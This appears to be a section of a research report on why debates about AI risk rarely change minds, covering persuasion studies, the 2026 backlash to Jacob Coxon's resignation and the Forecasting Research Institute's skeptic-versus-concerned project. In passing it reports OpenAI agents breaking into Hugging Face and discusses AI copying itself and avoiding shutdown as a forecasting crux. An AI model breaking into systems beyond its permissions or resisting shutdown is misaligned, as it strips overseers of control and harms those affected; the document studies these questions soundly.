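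| Study | Contact with the other side | Opinions | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 reposted messages a day for a month | Republicans moved away; Democrats did not reliably change | Not the main measure |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from one's own side for three months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Combs and colleagues | Anonymous chat over a week | Less polarized | No reliable change |
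| De Jong | Ten-minute anonymous chat | No reliable change | Warmer, but not 2–3 weeks later |
| Santoro and Broockman | Video call about a perfect day | No reliable change | Warmer, but not three months later |
| Santoro and Broockman | Video call about the two parties | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Of the experiments here, only Bail and colleagues' pushed opinions apart, and nobody in it talked to an opponent. That is encouraging for people who want to talk to their opponents, but people arguing about AI risk can't keep to a topic like their perfect day. The closest match to their situation is probably de Jong's middle group, who disagreed and still tried to understand each other. They chose to behave that way, though, and nobody knows whether telling people to do it would work as well.

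### Features of arguments that persuade

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post opinions that they want others to argue against. They explain their view in at least 500 characters and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analyzed more than 20,000 of these discussions. Although the posters had invited disagreement, nobody changed their view in about 70% of the busier discussions.

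When at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Early replies also did better among challengers new to the forum. Challengers who went back and forth with the author a little succeeded more often too, but in the 129 cases where a challenger replied to the author six or more times, none earned a delta.

People were more likely to change their view when more challengers responded, up to a point. But within a single line of argument, one challenger did better than several. Crowds therefore seem to help because of the variety of their arguments rather than their size, much as the card-puzzle groups gained from varied starting answers. If 30 safety researchers make the same objection to a skeptic's post, the 29 after the first probably add little.

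Tan and colleagues also compared 3,456 pairs of similar replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. In one pair, the poster believed that drivers should choose their own speed unless they were driving recklessly. One commenter asked who would decide what counts as reckless, which didn't persuade the poster. The commenter who did persuade them asked them to imagine catching up with a car doing 40 miles an hour on a highway where everyone else does 65.

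Successful replies were generally longer and calmer, with more links, more hedges and more words that the original poster hadn't used. Because longer replies contain more of almost everything, the researchers also compared the replies in each pair after cutting them to the same length. New vocabulary, links and calm wording were still associated with success, but hedges no longer clearly were.

These are only correlations. Long exchanges may fail because the people easiest to persuade have already changed their minds and left. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Habryka and Hadfield-Menell, who argued for days, should have stopped after five replies. Still, someone about to write a sixth reply should probably ask what it will add.

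Change My View differs from X mainly in that its posters have asked for objections and can concede without embarrassment, because the forum treats a changed view as a success for both people. Ben hasn't asked Ana to change his mind, and his followers may treat a concession as a defeat. Ana also can't easily tell whether he is open to persuasion. In a study by Tan and colleagues, people who saw pairs of opening posts did no better than guessing when asked which poster had later changed their view.

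### Scientists who argued in public about the pandemic

Scientists who argued about COVID-19 policy are the nearest parallel to AI researchers because they had a professional stake in their opinions, while voters and Reddit users have little. In October 2020, two groups of these scientists published opposing statements. The Great Barrington Declaration argued that lockdowns would do irreparable harm. It proposed that governments minimize deaths and social damage until the population reached herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune to stop infections from rising. The John Snow Memorandum rejected strategies that relied on immunity from natural infection.

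According to *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience*, people wrongly described the dispute as being for or against herd immunity. Any strategy would eventually reach herd immunity through some mix of infection and vaccination, so the two sides disagreed about what to do until then. A likely crux was whether a country could protect its most vulnerable people while the virus spread among everyone else. Evidence could help answer that question, but a signed statement is a bad way to pursue it because nobody can ask a list of signatories what would change their minds.

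Much of the dispute over COVID-19 lockdowns took the form of public letters. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a review critical of lockdowns, lists open letters to the governments of Canada and Australia, and an Australian Treasury economist's resignation letter. These resemble the 2023 statement on extinction from AI and Coxon's resignation thread. Such documents show the public who believes what, but they are addressed to governments and onlookers and don't answer the other side's objections.

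Events did more than argument to calm the dispute. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2021 opinion piece, observes that the idea of letting the virus spread lost its importance once vaccines arrived. The two sides no longer had to agree, because vaccines had mostly removed the choice between their plans. The underlying disagreement lasted much longer, and in 2025 *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* still argued that governments had dismissed alternatives without serious consideration.

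Some of the dissenters also felt that the other side had tried to silence them as well as arguing badly. *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy*, which is sympathetic to them, treats the response to scientists and doctors who questioned official policy as suppression. People who believe this have a reason to distrust the other side that new data on infections won't remove.

All of this seems to show distrust and few changed minds, but the evidence is one-sided. Scientists who quietly changed their minds in 2021 had little reason to write a paper about it, unlike those who still felt wronged. Finding out how common each outcome was would have required asking a large group of signatories for their estimates before and after the dispute. The parallel with AI is also imperfect, because the pandemic argument was mainly about policy. Governments had to choose within weeks, and people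 weighed the harms of lockdown against the harms of infection differently even when they agreed on the facts.

### What carries over to AI researchers

The most direct evidence comes from private, one-to-one interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all of them were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports their views on two arguments for worrying about advanced AI. One was Ana's argument that an intelligent system would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on it, and the most common objections were LeCun's, that designers wouldn't choose such an objective and that oversight would catch any problems.

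Five to six months after the interview, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interview, Gates asked 58 researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. Of 30 who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated whether they had changed their minds. There was no comparison group, so some of the researchers might have changed their views anyway as AI improved. A "lasting effect" could also be small, or could mean that someone had found a better reason to disagree. Still, few people dropped out in annoyance. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a companion analysis, reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted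 again replied. It also found weak evidence that the interviews affected newcomers to the subject more. If so, similar conversations would probably have less effect on X, where many of the people arguing have heard the main arguments dozens of times.

Expertise could make researchers harder to persuade, because they can think of more objections to an argument they dislike, or easier, because they can recognize a good one. Turner recognized one when Pope's comments led him to abandon four years of work. Who makes the argument may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports Gates's finding that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to more philosophical writing. It also mentions survey evidence that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how close people thought human-level AI was. Bengio, who had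 known the arguments for years before ChatGPT alarmed him, fits that pattern.

The chat experiments removed reputational pressure by making everyone anonymous. De Jong warns that his results may not hold in groups or when people can identify each other, and debates on X usually involve both conditions. Even his anonymous Conservatives adjusted their stated opinions for a single stranger. A well-known skeptic with thousands of followers has a reason to adjust in the other direction, so posts on X are a poor measure of whether researchers have changed their minds. A private survey would be better.

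The effects of contact, good or bad, probably last longer between people who know each other. The effect of one pleasant chat with a stranger fades within weeks, but AI researchers meet the same opponents for years, online and at conferences. De Jong thinks that several good conversations could have a more lasting effect. Several bad ones might too, and Hadfield-Menell had been through ten years of bad ones before his argument with Habryka. But people who already know each other have fewer false impressions to correct. About 18% of de Jong's participants wrote that their partner was more moderate or more civil than they had expected. Someone who has shared an office with an opponent is less likely to be surprised by this.

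Even with time and goodwill, researchers may keep their estimates, as most people did in the Forecasting Research Institute's months of joint work on AI risk. Readers who haven't yet taken a side may be the most likely to change their minds, but the political studies provide little evidence about them because Bail and colleagues recruited only people who identified with a party, and de Jong invited only those who had voted Labour or Conservative.

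## When arguments about claims become arguments about camps

Most people in the experiments on political conversation had picked a party before the researchers contacted them. The sides in the argument about AI risk are newer, and they form partly because people respond to a claim by questioning the motives of the person who made it. This was already happening in the autumn of 2023 among researchers who had been friends for years.

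### Four pioneers in 2023

That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks because they wanted strict regulation to shut down competition. VentureBeat followed the argument as it spread across X, LinkedIn and several opinion pages. Geoffrey Hinton, who was an awkward case for Ng's theory because he had quit Google that May, responded on X. Yoshua Bengio wrote in a Canadian newspaper that the risks were keeping him up at night. He and Hinton had also joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

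Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He added that "lying" was a big word that he hadn't used, and that some of the worried leaders were sincere but wrong. Ng's and LeCun's posts contain several kinds of claim, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Subject | What could test it |
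|---|---|---|
| Big companies are lying about some risks to shut down competition (Ng) | Motive | Internal documents or testimony |
| Overhyped risks could bring rules that suppress open-source AI (Ng) | Policy | What happens where such rules pass |
| Superhuman AI is not just around the corner (LeCun) | Technical | Progress over the next few years |
| Superhuman AI will not share all the characteristics of current language models (LeCun) | Technical | The design of later systems |
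| Worried leaders have an "unwarranted superiority complex" (LeCun) | Character | Hard to say |

LeCun's two technical claims were the most useful part of his post, but he presented the opposite beliefs as symptoms of a superiority complex. Anyone who wanted to argue with him about timing would first have had to deny being arrogant. The timing claim has since been partly tested, because Todd found that AI progressed faster than most people forecast, but nobody has proposed a similar test for the superiority complex.

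People on either side can also be accused of self-interest. Ng suspected the motives of companies that might gain from strict rules, but Meta gave its models away and had a reason to oppose such rules. These companies' interests don't show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he wasn't protecting an employer, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

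Ng, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio stayed friends. Ng posted a photograph from Hinton's retirement party, and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio to show that people can disagree about important things and still get along. A year earlier, LeCun and Hinton had been allies against Gary Marcus and others who said progress in deep learning had "hit a wall". Most people reading their posts had no history of friendship or alliance with anyone on the other side.

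### Leahy and Verdon

*Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a three-hour podcast episode released in February 2024, named two camps in its title. The "doomer" was Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, the company whose public debates Hubinger had criticized. His opponent was Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement under the name Beff Jezos.

The conversation was friendlier than advertised. The moderator barely intervened, and both men said afterwards that the discussion had been good. They spent much of it on competition, regulation and the dangers of centralized control, which are mostly questions of policy and values. Leahy said that he and Verdon had similar pictures of how the world works. A blogger on the safety side, who took timestamped notes, agreed and thought several of Verdon's questions to Leahy had no good answers yet. The blogger's main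 complaint was that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones.

After the debate, Verdon went back to posting memes on X, accused Leahy of grandstanding and claimed that he had called for violence. Leahy had been explaining that societies limit competition and that the state ultimately enforces those limits by force. Verdon had told him at the time that this was a mistake, but hadn't seemed seriously concerned. Verdon's followers, some of whom put the e/acc label in their profiles, now got a version in which a safety advocate had threatened people. To check it against the recording, they would have had to find the right moment in three hours of audio.

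Safety supporters on LessWrong criticized Leahy and their own side as well as the accelerationists. One worried that a tribal conflict with the accelerationists was slowly taking hold among safety supporters too and could damage the community's judgment. Another thought Leahy's combative public image reflected badly on AI safety. A third compared the accelerationists' enthusiasm for growth to cancer. When a commenter used the film *Don't Look Up* to warn that safety advocates must stay calm in interviews, another reader marked the comment down for treating fiction as evidence, even though its conclusion might be true. That reader held an ally to the standard they would presumably apply to an opponent, which is hard to do during a conflict between camps.

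### The backlash of September 2026

In his resignation thread of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon made claims that people could have argued about. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing towards AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Skeptics could have asked what a plan would need to contain, or whether AI can improve itself in the way both men feared.

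Instead, many critics asked who was behind the thread. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes the case made by the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, when attention most affects how the algorithm ranks them. He linked the accounts to funding networks backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both of whom had invested in Anthropic. Thayer thought this was the start of a publicity operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called it a "psy op".

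Critics also revived Ng's theory that the leading companies spread fear to bring about rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. The theory fits OpenAI badly. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most AI regulation.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the longtime AI researcher Ben Goertzel said he had at first taken Coxon's story more or less at face value. He changed his mind when he learned that Coxon had been involved with effective altruism before he worked on large language models. Coxon had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that Moskovitz helped to set up, though Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel accepted that Coxon was a capable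 engineer and that his fears seemed heartfelt. He objected that Coxon already had these fears when he took the job, while the public heard about a programmer who became alarmed by what he saw there.

Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organization. If the sources are right, he said something false about his own campaign, which would be a reason to check his other statements about events only he witnessed.

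Other critics turned to organizations. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The group objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. It also called METR Anthropic's favored evaluator. The chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on the quality of METR's tests, but the claim about Anthropic deserves an answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may test its systems less strictly.

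Republican senator Ted Cruz's early alarm suggested that AI risk might not become a partisan issue. But within weeks, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's slogan that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Most of the members of Congress who called for action after Coxon's thread were Democrats. This looks much like the politicization Critch and Krueger feared in 2020.

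The people accused had some answers. Coxon had written in his thread that it was not a marketing stunt. Moskovitz and Tallinn have said they invested in Anthropic to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI. Safety groups had faced similar charges a year earlier, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested that some served their own interests or those of billionaires. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. That reply was also about motives, so it didn't bring anyone closer to answering the technical questions.

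Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, gave perhaps the most useful account of the publicity. He thinks the probability of human extinction from AI is too low to be worth discussing, so he had no obvious reason to protect Coxon. He still thought Coxon was acting in good faith, and he criticized people who went through Coxon's account data and personal life. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspected that he had also asked safety groups to spread the thread. Lambert considered this normal practice. He concluded that there was no conspiracy because nobody involved seemed to know how far the posts would spread.

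### What Model Republic found

On September 25, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) asked in turn who was behind the critics. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. All nine predated Coxon's resignation and spiked right after it. Johnston thinks an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need to pace AI development also contributed.

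He concluded that overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organizations had produced and spread much of the criticism. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action (another industry-aligned group), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the All-In podcast. But he also found that people with no known industry ties had posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismissed the safety warnings as industry hype.

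The timing is weak evidence of coordination. A post with 173 million views would set off a burst of criticism even if the critics had never spoken to each other. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were promoting these attacks, so we can't tell from his data what share of the criticism came from them. And one of his nine lines, that existing liability law can serve in place of new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument. By counting it as part of a backlash, he treats an opponent's reason as a symptom, much as LeCun had done in 2023.

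Model Republic has interests of its own. Its website links to the accounts of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Johnston founded to put pressure on AI companies. He conceded that many well-funded groups are working to publicize AI risk and that they deserve skepticism too. He concluded that the accusation of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Model Republic's November investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, looked for payments as well as ties. It reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been taking money to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. If the investigation is right, it matters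 more than the September analysis, because a person who works for a venture capital firm may sincerely believe that regulation is harmful, while a paid post tells readers very little about what its author believes.

The most serious accusation came before Coxon resigned. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* cites reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and alleges that the network paid for fake accounts that called for violence in the other side's name. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry's political influence, so it is not a neutral source either.

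Both sides of the AI risk debate have well-funded supporters. According to Gage's figures, committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Supporters of faster development spent $27.9 million of it, and AI safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter, while safety committees became a major source of money. Anyone who rejects arguments because their supporters are well funded would now have to reject nearly all arguments from both sides.

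### Communities built around the conflict

Most of the accounts Johnston studied belong to people with large audiences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured hostility among ordinary users of Reddit, a site divided into communities called subreddits. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen oppose AI, four support it, two are for debate between the sides, and four discuss AI in general.

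After removing deleted and very short posts, the researchers had a language model label the remaining 335,647. It counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Criticism of a company didn't count unless it became insulting. In the communities formed around the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in communities that support AI and 29.1% in those that oppose it, but rates varied so much between subreddits that this difference could be due to chance.

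The targets of toxic posts also differed. In the general communities, about two-thirds of these posts attacked AI systems and companies. In the pro-AI communities, about two-thirds attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it. Some moderators had stopped looking at what people wrote. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Three years later, a user of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI communities.

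More attention did not make the polarized communities more hostile. When a new image generator caused a controversy in March 2025, posts in these communities rose by 141%, but the share that was toxic stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April. The September 2026 backlash may have followed the same pattern, since Johnston found a surge in old lines of attack. But the Reddit data ends three months before that backlash, and X does not separate its communities, so a surge there reaches people who never chose to join the argument.

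These percentages are weak evidence about technical disagreement over AI risk. Subreddits with "art" or "artist" in their names supplied about 37% of the labeled posts from the polarized communities, and much of the argument there is about whether AI images are theft or deserve to be called art. AIDangers, the subreddit whose name is closest to AI risk, supplied about 2%. People who want to argue about when superintelligence will arrive probably go to a general community such as singularity. The general communities' combined rate stayed below 8% every month.

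Zhang and colleagues also left comments and images out of their toxicity figures. Reddit users answer each other in the comments, so the study measured how people open discussions but not how they treat someone who disagrees. In a human-checked sample, about 27% of the posts the model flagged weren't toxic, and it missed about 21% of the toxic ones. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of more than six to one. But the comparison doesn't show that joining a camp makes people hostile, because people who enjoy conflict may seek out communities centered on it.

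### People who cross the lines

Some people in these arguments don't fit the camps their opponents assign them to. Musk called the reaction to Coxon a psy op, yet Johnston lists him with Amodei and Sam Altman among the company leaders who endorsed finding ways to pace AI development. In 2025, Joshua Achiam publicly criticized how OpenAI, his employer, treated its nonprofit critics. Boeree, a former poker champion who hosts debates, persuaded Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, to each make the best case for the other's view of AI policy.

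Lambert takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but doesn't expect extinction, a combination he described as "a very narrow path". He thinks the September episode made positions like this harder to hold, and he expects more accelerationists to dismiss every kind of safety work as the product of mass delusion. If people like him have to pick a side, the debate will have fewer of the surprising validators whom Bristow and colleagues consider so important.

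### When motive is evidence

A person's motives matter most when others have to take their word for something. Coxon was partly a witness to what happens inside Anthropic, which few outsiders can see, so Goertzel was right to think Coxon's earlier beliefs were relevant, though that leaves open how much they should change a reader's mind.

Suppose an employee who joined with no strong views has a 2% chance of resigning in alarm if the company is careful and a 20% chance if it is reckless. Resignation is ten times as likely at a reckless company, so a reader who began at even odds should now put the chance of recklessness at about 91%. Now suppose an employee who was already worried has a 20% chance of resigning if the company is careful and a 40% chance if it is reckless. Resignation is then only twice as likely at a reckless company, so the same reader should put the chance of recklessness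 at about 67%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Coxon's past makes his resignation weaker evidence, though still evidence. In Goertzel's version of the story, Coxon also left two months before his shares in the company vested, which suggests that his alarm was sincere.

None of this applies to an argument that readers can check for themselves. If Coxon says that AI that can do research will speed up the development of better AI, his scholarship can't make that true or false. The same goes for the accelerationists' claim that strict regulation would help China, no matter who pays to promote it.

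Funding also matters when people treat a crowd as evidence. Eighty influencers promoting one sponsor's articles should count as roughly one opinion. Thayer had a fair point of the same kind. If the accounts that first spread Coxon's thread shared funders, their enthusiasm was not independent support. But the concern inside AI companies did not depend on those accounts, since Johnston reports that in July, two months before the thread, more than 1,000 employees of these companies had endorsed pacing AI development.

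One way to tell whether a question about motive has replaced the argument is to ask the accuser what they would change their mind about if their suspicion proved false. If Thayer learned that nobody had funded the accounts that spread Coxon's thread, he might withdraw the charge of a publicity operation, but he would probably not think AI any more dangerous. A safety researcher who dismisses an accelerationist as an investor protecting a portfolio should face the same question.

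Lambert did give his readers something to argue with. He disclosed that he supports open models and felt exposed because he expected severe restrictions on them if someone used one in a deliberate attack. He then argued that using AI to help with AI research would bring smaller gains than the leading companies expect, because people remain a bottleneck and the systems are still weak at intuition and creativity. One reader answered him point by point and asked him to treat the objections as sincere. The reader argued that a loss of control didn't depend on self-improvement, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without it. The reader guessed that the two of them simply disagreed about whether AI would keep improving as fast as it had for the past several years.

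## What slower and more structured debate achieves

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with differing views on AI risk to work out why they disagreed. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on questions and methods and then work through them together.

In an earlier project in 2022, the institute gave specialists and superforecasters four months to discuss threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. It was unclear whether they had listened to each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before the project, and had a dozen other questions to discuss. The 2023 project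 therefore dealt only with AI.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group. The institute also looked for people who would cooperate.

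The participants wrote forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator who asked follow-up questions. Moderators also stepped in on the forum a few times when people became combative.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Skeptics had extra reading on the case for AI risk and three question sessions with experts, including one from DeepMind. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar reading or sessions on the skeptical case for the concerned group, so the project was a better test of whether the case for AI risk persuades skeptics than of whether the skeptical case persuades concerned people.

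Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe was defined as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
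| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

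The two groups did learn to describe each other's views. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what those opponents wrote. Every call also included a similar test. Habryka had proposed one to Hadfield-Menell on X, but neither man completed it.

Skeptics often listed precaution as a strong argument for concern, since even an unlikely catastrophe deserves care. The concerned group rarely used this argument, which people don't need if they think the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

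Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is not the main reason the groups disagree. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still felt the other group had misunderstood them.

### How much an answer is worth

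Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average.

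In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her current 20%, because someone who expects to become more worried on balance should already be more worried.

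A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.2173. It would be 0.2575 if her probability rose to 28% and 0.1887 if it fell to 15.7%. Her expected uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887, or 0.2128. Learning the answer would thus reduce her uncertainty by 0.0045 on average, about 2% of the reduction she would get from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen.

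This question counted as a good one, similar to the best ones for the concerned group. Any answer would move Alice's estimate by at least four points but leave about 98% of her uncertainty. A person can therefore have a real crux and still learn little from it about the larger question.

### The cruxes they found

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If an evaluator reached that conclusion, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. If none did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%.

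Learning whether an evaluator finds these abilities would do little to bring the two sides closer. One skeptic, whom the researchers call Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael put it at 22.9%. If an evaluator did find the abilities, the gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly. If not, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. After weighting each result by how likely the two participants thought it was, the researchers expected the answer to reduce their disagreement by about one point, or 5%.

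An alarming incident could therefore widen the gap even if it worried everyone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. That incident is relevant to this crux but doesn't settle it, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were five well-known alignment researchers. The median skeptic would learn nothing if those five changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of whether convincing new evidence had appeared. This supports the case that Bristow and colleagues make for surprising validators, since a worried superforecaster could influence skeptics more than another worried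 alignment researcher could.

Several popular topics mattered very little. Fast economic growth in the United States, a law requiring tests of AI systems, and a partisan split over AI would not have changed the median estimate in either group. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. By Todd's account, AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems, so both groups seem to have underestimated it. But the median skeptic had said that such a result would barely affect the risk, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried. People who argue on X about what the latest mathematical result means for extinction may be arguing about something that would barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

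Someone who starts at 0.1% also can't expect to raise that estimate much without contradicting themselves. If Blake's group thought there was more than a 10% chance that they would later put the risk at 1%, their current estimate would have to be higher than 0.1%. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so several surprises together might narrow the gap more than any one of them would.

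The forecasts were unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question, their median forecast was that two AI incidents with growing death tolls would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, their median forecast was that such incidents would lower the risk to 17%. They had also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, but the political response that spring led several of them to change their minds. Learning the answer to a question that looks like someone's crux may therefore not change their mind. Structured interviews may find better questions. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used interviews with 24 experts and superforecasters to produce 75 questions.

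### What they still disagreed about

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would have at least one of several terrible effects, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within a thousand years. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

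One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found those dates hard to interpret, because humans might stop being the main force by choosing to follow AI advisers who served them well. The reader also thought the focus on extinction was misleading, because other extremely bad outcomes seemed perhaps five times as likely. But the two groups still disagreed when catastrophe was defined more broadly. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%.

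A participant whom the researchers call Teshi gave the clearest explanation of the gap. Skeptics tend to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five steps, each with a 50% chance, one side gets a 3% chance of extinction and the other a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic doesn't show which list to start from. Skeptics chose theirs because the world usually changes slowly, and concerned people chose theirs because many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

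Much of the remaining disagreement was about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. These are mostly forecasts and claims about causes, as in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied. Weeks of paid, moderated discussion left the estimates far apart, so a thread on X that also fails to bring them together is weak evidence against the platform. A fairer test is whether people who argue there can restate each other's views afterwards.

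### Four researchers on a stage

A staged debate is much quicker. On June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in a Munk Debate that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each speaker had six minutes to open, and after short rebuttals the four talked freely for about 40 minutes.

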